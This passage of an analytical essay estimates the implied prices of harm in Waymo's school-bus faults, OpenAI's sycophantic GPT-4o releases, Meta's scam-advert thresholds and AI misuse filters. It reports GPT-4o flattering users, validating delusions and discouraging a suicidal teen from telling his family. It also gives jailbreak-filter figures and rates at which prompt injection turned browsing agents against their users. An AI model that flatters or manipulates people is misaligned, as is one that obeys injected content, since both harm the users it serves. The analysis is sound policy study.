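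These assumptions favour Waymo, because robotaxis drive many miles without passengers, and nobody would replace those miles. Even so, the argument has some force against a citywide pause. It has very little force against keeping cars away from a few bus stops, because a restriction that displaced 1% as many miles would cause only 1% as many extra deaths.

Waymo's better average crash record also doesn't show that its cars were better around school buses. Koopman compares 24 tickets for about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 1 per 100 for cars driven by people in Austin. A robotaxi drives perhaps four times as far in a week as a private car, but Waymo's rate is still about three times as high after adjusting for distance. People also learned from being caught, since the district's police found that about 98% of ticketed drivers didn't get a second ticket that term.

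Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each specific situation. Applied to every rare situation, this standard could keep a car off the road even if it would save many lives. The standard is easier to defend for a stopped school bus, where the law is clear and the safe response is to wait. The children crossing the road also bear the risk without benefiting from the taxi service.

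The argument from averages has an influential precedent in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND. They modelled the effects of introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. By its own figures, Waymo has since far exceeded that 10% improvement.

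But the model assumed that the cars would become safer over time, and the school bus fault shows that an update can make them worse at something they previously did well. Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its miles on earlier software, so those miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

RAND also compared dates for introducing the whole technology, whereas the operator of an existing fleet can withdraw part of its service. Waymo did so at least three times in 2026. On 20 April an empty car drove into a flooded section of road, and the same day the company restricted driving in areas at risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company decided on a recall four days later, before it had a final fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two restrictions on freeway driving. The company imposed the first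 after six incidents in April in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and kept the restriction until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began to resume it on 25 June, after starting to update the software.

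Waymo was therefore willing to give up more than five weeks of normal freeway service for a fault with no reported injuries. Flooded roads and construction zones endanger Waymo's passengers as well as other people, which may explain why the company was more cautious. Its managers may also have learned from the criticism in Austin, or found these restrictions cheaper than closing for eight hours every school day.

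## OpenAI's GPT-4o and harm to vulnerable users

School bus cameras let outsiders count Waymo's mistakes, but OpenAI had no comparable count when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or unwell. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the version it restored was also sycophantic, and paying customers could still choose GPT-4o until February 2026. By then, users and bereaved families were suing OpenAI over suicides and mental breakdowns.

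### The April 2025 release

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one carries. For the April update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

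The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares a small share of users given the new version with other users, those who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests before release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

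OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it relied on the metrics. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an exchange in which a user reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user.

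OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the metrics looked good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not disclosed its internal benchmarks for releasing a model, and asked who had approved the update and what score it had needed.

### How an unmeasured harm gets a price of zero

When a company chooses between versions of a model by their test results, a harm it doesn't test for has no weight in the decision, however much its managers would pay to prevent it. Ford's analysts put too low a value on a death, but OpenAI's tests didn't measure users' mental breakdowns at all, so nobody had to decide how much preventing one was worth.

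The same thing can happen earlier, in training. Suppose the main reward signal gives a frank answer 8 points out of 10 and a flattering answer 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings have a 20% weight, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. Once their weight passes 43%, the flattering answer scores higher, and at 50% it leads 7.0 to 6.5. An engineer who raises that weight may only want to give users more of what they like, and the change will look successful because scores will rise.

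In one respect, harm to users counted in favour of shipping. If a lonely person starts to depend on ChatGPT and opens it every day, the extra visits improve the new version's results in an A/B test that tracks usage.

A/B tests are also too small to catch rare harms. Suppose an update puts one extra user in 10 million in hospital each week. A week's test on a million people could easily detect a small rise in the share who came back the next day, but it would probably show no rise in hospital stays, even if OpenAI could see hospital records. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so after a full release the update would put 50 extra people in hospital every week. If each stay counts as a serious injury on the transport department's scale, that is about $75 million of harm a week.

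### Engagement targets and internal warnings

OpenAI's account describes a gap in its testing, but a *New York Times* investigation suggests that commercial goals also played a part. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. One candidate update, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

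The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too quick to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning before the release but no test result supporting it.

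OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence even earlier, when an app called Replika used the company's technology to create AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

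OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. OpenAI therefore took about four days to fix the worst version, but more than three months to fix the milder fault. The choice to keep GG is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the original release, because by then the company knew about the problem.

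Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025. It periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The true number of cases may be much higher, because reporters can find only some of them. However, some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. The crises occurred over months, so HH's four days in general use cannot explain most of them. OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

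User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before HH. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this training did not do noticeably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the training made the model more popular, and OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users.

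OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times* that it pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But a return rate counts both people who come back because ChatGPT is useful and people who can't stop talking to it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused those outcomes, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

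### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers in the table are the shares of users reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), multiplied by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
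|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts the total at about three million people a week, the sum of the three rows. OpenAI warns that the rows overlap, so the number of separate people is smaller. The number affected over a year could be larger, since different people may show these signs in different weeks.

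The estimates also depend on how accurately OpenAI detects rare symptoms. If 160,000 users really had symptoms of psychosis or mania, a system that found them all but wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 other users would flag about 560,000 people, 400,000 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The estimates could also be too low, because a user may be seriously ill without revealing it to a chatbot.

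Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in crisis would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and some will turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. If all 1.2 million people with suicidal plans had made them before opening ChatGPT, it would have caused none of those plans, but a bad answer could still have made someone more likely to carry one out.

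Psychiatrists draw a similar distinction for delusions. Keith Sakata has treated 12 hospital patients for what *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) calls AI-induced psychosis. He says in the article that the technology may not introduce a delusion but can accept it as true and reflect it back. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for much of the period these cases cover, so it could account for most of them even if it was no more dangerous than its rivals.

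OpenAI could measure the effect much better than outsiders can, because it already assigns users at random to different versions of its models. If 0.07% of users on one version show signs of psychosis or mania, an experiment with about 2.4 million people on each version would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase in that rate. The two groups together would make up about 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The experiment would replace a guess about extra harm with an estimate, though the result would need careful interpretation because a warmer model may lead people to disclose more distress without causing any.

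### New safeguards and their measured effect

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve how GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, responded to people in distress. It also expanded access to crisis lines, suggested breaks during long sessions, and moved sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimates that in ordinary use, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. The baseline is the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5, which had already replaced GPT-4o as the default.

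Clinicians found that in difficult conversations, the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about mental health, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. On a separate automated test of hard mental health conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose these cases because its models handled them badly, so the scores do not represent ordinary use.

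These results show that the answers improved, but not that 65% fewer people came to harm, because nobody has established how often a bad answer leads to a hospital stay or a death. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the campaign group Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but found that GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations and reported a rate above 95% on its own tests.

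OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, so it would now test a version like HH for some of the harms that nobody measured in April 2025. The company's framework for catastrophic risks would not have helped, because it covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. After an outcry from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

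*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by To Vima, recounts a public question session in late October in which Altman discussed the model. He said it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but that others loved it and paying adults could keep it for the time being. By then, OpenAI knew of the danger and was still selling the model.

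The company was also under growing commercial pressure. That same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* recounts that in December Altman called for "better use of user signals". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers. Making a model more flattering is one way to meet a target for daily users, though such a target doesn't require it.

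On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said publicly that newer models offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to people the *Journal* interviewed, officials inside the company said OpenAI was also retiring the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The announcement did not mention this. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that OpenAI continued to offer the model to outside developers.

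### What an implied price would require

To work out an implied price, an analyst needs to know how many customers GPT-4o retained, how much revenue each brought in, and how many extra serious harms the model caused. The best decision to examine is OpenAI's choice to bring the model back in August 2025, because the company already had GPT-5 as an alternative. The inputs below are hypothetical, except the subscription price of $20 a month.

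Suppose 500,000 subscribers used GPT-4o regularly and 10% of them would have cancelled without it. Keeping those 50,000 subscribers for six months would bring in $6 million. At the federal value of $14.2 million per death, keeping the model available would break even at 0.42 extra deaths, or one for every 1.2 million users. Four extra hospital stays, each counted as a serious injury, would also offset the revenue. The table shows the implied price per death.

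| Net extra deaths in six months | If 10% would have cancelled | If 50% would have cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $60 million | $300 million |
| 1 | $6 million | $30 million |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $6 million |

Each figure is an upper bound, and the range is so wide that the decision reveals almost nothing about the price OpenAI put on the harm without better data. The April release reveals even less, because OpenAI had no test it could use to estimate the harm.

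Counting deaths would not narrow the range much. At roughly the average American suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 35 of the 500,000 subscribers would die by suicide in six months whichever model they used. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about six, enough to hide five extra deaths. OpenAI would have to measure something more common, such as the rate of conversations that show signs of crisis.

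The table gives net deaths because GPT-4o may also have saved lives. If it prevented as many deaths as it caused, bringing it back would imply no price for a death. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who says the model made her more confident, thought that withdrawing it could lead to suicides. As with the accounts of harm, nobody knows what would have happened with another chatbot or none.

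Subscription revenue also leaves out part of what users gained. If each of the 500,000 subscribers would have paid an extra $5 a month to keep GPT-4o, the model was worth another $15 million to them over six months. That would raise the break-even point from 0.42 extra deaths to about 1.5. OpenAI has appealed to the principle of "treating adults like adults", and most of the risk fell on people who had chosen the model, as it did with Tysabri. A taxi passing a school bus, by contrast, endangers children who did not choose the risk.

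But Tysabri patients knew the danger, and staff monitored them for it. A person in the middle of a delusion cannot easily judge whether a chatbot is reinforcing it. Limiting GPT-4o to paying customers did not screen out vulnerable people, and may have selected for those most attached to it. Some of the harm also reached people who had never agreed to the risk, since at least one lawsuit concerns a user who killed someone else.

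OpenAI could route sensitive conversations to a safer model instead of keeping GPT-4o unchanged or withdrawing it. This was better than either alternative if it prevented most of the harm and drove away few customers. OpenAI was doing this by September or October 2025, but officials still found the remaining harm hard to contain.

### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. A later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "maximize engagement". The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August, when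 the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October; Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. To win on the main charge, they would need to show only that OpenAI misled people about the risk, not that it undervalued a life.

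OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By then the company faced dozens of private suits and one from British Columbia. Later in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

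The cases could reveal the evidence needed to estimate an implied price. Grimshaw's trial put Ford's crash tests and the cost of each remedy on the public record. The equivalents for GPT-4o would include the A/B results for HH, the messages in the Slack channel on sycophancy, and any estimate of how many vulnerable users an update would affect. Employees told the *Times* about the first two. A January 2025 strategy paper, which The Decoder describes as leaked, presents ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that competes with human interaction. The paper is evidence of commercial ambition but doesn't show how much harm managers expected.

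On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. One of them is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. If the court applies California's usual rule on product design, OpenAI could defend GPT-4o by arguing that the model's benefits outweighed its risks, but jurors may punish a company for weighing lives against benefits at all. Users like Estrella would be OpenAI's best witnesses, but the company would also have to explain why a less sycophantic model could not have helped them just as much.

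## Meta's scam adverts and the misuse filters on language models

A company that screens for harm with an automatic filter has to decide how likely harm must be before the filter blocks something. That threshold implies how the company weighs a mistaken block against a missed harm, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than OpenAI left with GPT-4o. The best-documented example is Meta's treatment of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also builds AI models, but this case concerns its advertising business.

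### From a cut-off to a price

Suppose a filter estimates the probability, p, that an advertiser is a scammer. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly blocking an honest advertiser and C2 the cost of wrongly allowing a scammer. Blocking is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Allowing has an expected cost of p × C2. Blocking is therefore better when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

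Block when p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

A company that considers a wrongful ban and a missed scammer equally bad should block an advertiser once the probability that it is a scammer reaches 50%. If a missed scammer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful ban, the company should block at 1%. An outsider who knows the cut-off, t, can calculate how the company implicitly weighs the two mistakes from C1 ÷ C2 = t ÷ (1 − t), where C1 is the harm of a wrongful ban and C2 is the harm of a missed scammer.

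This only works if the probabilities are accurate, so that 95 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 95% are scammers. It also assumes that the company can only block or allow an advertiser.

### Meta's 95% rule

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher, according to internal documents that the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described in November 2025, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. By the formula, that threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, keeping about 90 scammers to protect about 10 honest businesses.

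The 95% cut-off is hard to justify if victims' losses count in full. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest business $2,000 in lost profit and a missed scammer takes $20,000 from victims. The cut-off should then be about 9%. A 95% cut-off would be right only if a wrongful ban cost $380,000.

But Meta had a third option. In 2024 it began charging suspected scammers more to win its advertising auctions, which its staff called "penalty bids". This option changes the ratio implied by a 95% cut-off. Suppose the higher price halves the harm a scammer does and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Moving from the penalty to a ban would then avert half of C2 and add nine-tenths of C1, so the implied ratio would be about 11 instead of 19. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that in tests the penalties reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

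The calculation changes if Meta ignores victims and considers only its own finances. Scammers pay for adverts just as honest businesses do, so a ban loses revenue either way. A 95% cut-off would then make sense if each dollar earned from a scammer eventually cost the company about $1.05 in fines, lost users and other damage.

Meta expected fines to cost it much less than that. Its staff put annual revenue from "higher risk" scam adverts, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion. They anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, or about 14 cents per dollar of one year's revenue from those adverts. If Meta had cared only about fines, it would have banned nobody, so it must have given some weight to other things. Stone said neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams on the platforms.

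Meta was also more lenient with bigger customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more adverts and so collect more strikes by accident, which explains part of the gap. But large scammers also reach more victims. If C1 and C2 both grow with an advertiser's spending, the cut-off should stay the same. Meta's higher tolerance for big spenders suggests it gave more weight to revenue than to victims.

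### A cap on what enforcement could cost

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The cap counted revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as from scams. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. This cap limited the revenue Meta would give up to reduce harm, whereas the aviation regulator's limit of three deaths applied to the harm itself.

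Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts it considered riskiest. Even if the team had made no mistakes, it could have removed only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the cap.

Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this. The company planned to reduce scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% of its revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the cap, so Meta either treated the cap as flexible or expected most of the reduction to come from elsewhere.

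The 10.1% is the source of the most quoted figure in the documents, a projection that Meta would earn $16 billion in 2024 from adverts for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected one. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta's choices in China are better evidence of its priorities, because the company already knew what enforcement could achieve. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. On annual sales of $18 billion, a drop of that size is worth about $1.8 billion a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,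 had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

Meta also declined to verify every advertiser's identity, a step Google had largely taken. Its staff estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 sales. In places that required verification, scam adverts fell by as much as 29%. If they fell by 29% worldwide and victims' losses fell in proportion, victims would save $2 billion a year if they had been losing $6.9 billion a year to scam adverts. For their savings to match the full lost revenue as well, they would have to have been losing $34 billion a year.

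Victims probably lost more than the lower figure, since scammers were spending about $7 billion a year on the riskiest adverts alone and would not keep doing so unless they took in more. The higher figure is too high a threshold, because the revenue Meta would lose from scammers is not a loss to society. Stone called verification useful but "not a silver bullet".

Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits on the island, so Meta complied. But its systems then showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries, and one employee noted that the harm would move there along with the revenue. A high fine in one country can therefore protect people there while exposing people elsewhere to more scams.

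### Regulators and courts

Meta may have underestimated the fines. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken the law on digital services, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It said Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm from scam adverts was, and that its measures against them were weak. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue topped $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), so a fine could exceed $12 billion, 12 times what Meta's staff had anticipated. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding.

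Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to do so. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped to design scam adverts and aim them at the people most likely to respond. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year.

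Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but Meta's AI tools may weaken that protection. When Horwitz bought test adverts promising impossible returns, Meta's software offered to rewrite them and suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In March 2026 a federal judge let investors pursue a case over fraudulent adverts that scammers had allegedly made with such tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026).

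The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Section 230 doesn't cover new material a company's model creates. He also describes a judge who was impatient with Meta's argument that only software had reviewed an advert. The judge reasoned that Meta had chosen the software and could not use it to plead ignorance. By that reasoning, a company is responsible for the cut-off it sets.

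Victims may still lose in court. A California judge threw out a proposed class action over AI-assisted investment adverts because federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Goldman told American Banker, in *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, that Section 230 could still protect Meta from Santa Clara County's suit. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that in July another group of Facebook users was asking a federal appeals court to let its case proceed.

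### What misuse filters cost

Developers of language models use the same kind of cut-off in misuse filters, classifiers that block requests or answers judged too likely to help cause harm. A missed harm can be far worse than a mistaken block. If a mistaken block wastes 10 cents' worth of a user's time, and answering a harmful request causes $1,000 of expected harm, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Most of the requests it blocks may be innocent, even if the developer has set the cut-off correctly.

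Anthropic has published unusually complete figures for its filters. In a January 2025 paper, the company tested filters it calls constitutional classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The filters reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

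Such figures imply an exchange rate between false refusals and harmful answers prevented, but that rate depends on how common harmful requests are. The table is based on the assumptions that both versions stop 81.6 of every 100 attempted jailbreaks, the difference between 86% and 4.4%, and that all the added refusals are false.

| Share of requests that are jailbreaks | False refusals per harmful answer prevented, 2025 filter | The same, 2026 filter |
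|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 470 | 61 |
| 1 in 10 million | 47,000 | 6,100 |

Suppose jailbreaks make up 1 in 100,000 requests, each request costs one cent to process and each false refusal costs a user 10 cents. For every 10 million requests, the 2025 filter would add $23,700 in computing costs and $3,800 in false refusals, and would prevent about 82 harmful answers, at $337 each. At the federal value of $14.2 million per death, the filter would be worth its cost if at least 1 in 42,000 of those answers would have led to a death. The 2026 filter would cost about $18 per answer prevented, so the threshold would fall to 1 in 770,000.

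On these assumptions, a developer that installs the filter therefore values preventing a harmful answer at more than $337. Most of that cost is for computing, so the false refusals that users complain about may matter less to the decision than the computing does.

An average rate of false refusals also doesn't show which users receive them. If biologists send 1% of all requests and receive every false refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% means the filter wrongly blocks 5% of their requests.

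### Why base rates matter

Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of exposure to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. The paper illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The last column below applies the formula.

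| Type of request | Refused in tests | Share of real requests | Answered per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last two rows differ from the paper's printed results, about 11,500 and 1,200, which don't follow from its own formula. On the corrected figures, the model refused a larger share of sexual requests than of violent ones but answered about six times as many sexual requests. One answer about self-harm may do more damage than many explicit stories, so these counts alone don't establish which category is more dangerous. Only 36 of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between levels of severity.

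Potential harm also depends on the number of users. In scenarios about teenagers who had attempted suicide, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but estimated that OpenAI's model had about 14 times the potential for harm. This was mainly because they assumed ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure and don't count injuries, but they illustrate why the same failure rate may be tolerable for a small service and alarming for a large one.

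### Attacks that still succeed at release

Agents that browse the web face another kind of misuse, in which attackers use online content to turn the agent against its user. Developers have released such agents knowing that some attacks would succeed. OpenAI's system card for Operator, released in January 2025, reported that attacks succeeded 23% of the time across 31 test scenarios, down from 62% without safeguards. A separate monitor provided further protection. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of 11.2% for its browser agent, down from 23.6%, and limited the first release to 1,000 subscribers. That November it reported about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. The companies used different tests, so the figures don't show whose agent was safer.

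To turn a success rate into expected harm, an analyst needs to know how often agents meet attacks and how much each successful attack costs. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and met an attack in 1 of every 10,000, a 1% success rate would mean 10 successful attacks a day, and an 11.2% rate would mean 112. At an average loss of $500 per successful attack, the higher rate would add about $51,000 a day in losses.

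The frequency of attacks is unlikely to stay fixed, though, because criminals will attack more often if attacks are profitable. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the vulnerable software did not make the sensors fail more often. If fewer attacks succeed, criminals may also attempt fewer, so harm may fall by more than the simple multiplication implies. A popular agent may also attract more attacks than its developer saw in testing.

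### Prices and limits

All these calculations let a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a framework that allows this for some harms and forbids it for others. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. It applies to a whole system, including the choice of model, the checks on its answers and the point at which a human takes over. For each request, the developer calculates:

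Net value = U − λ × (computing + retries + human review + Σ p × L)

U is the value of correctly completed work. For each type of failure that has a defensible price, p is its probability and L is the damage it does. The factor λ converts damage into the same units as U, and equals 1 if both are in money. Severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, don't appear in this sum. Each instead has a fixed budget, which is the maximum probability allowed. The developer first rules out every system that exceeds a budget, then picks the one with the highest net value from the rest.

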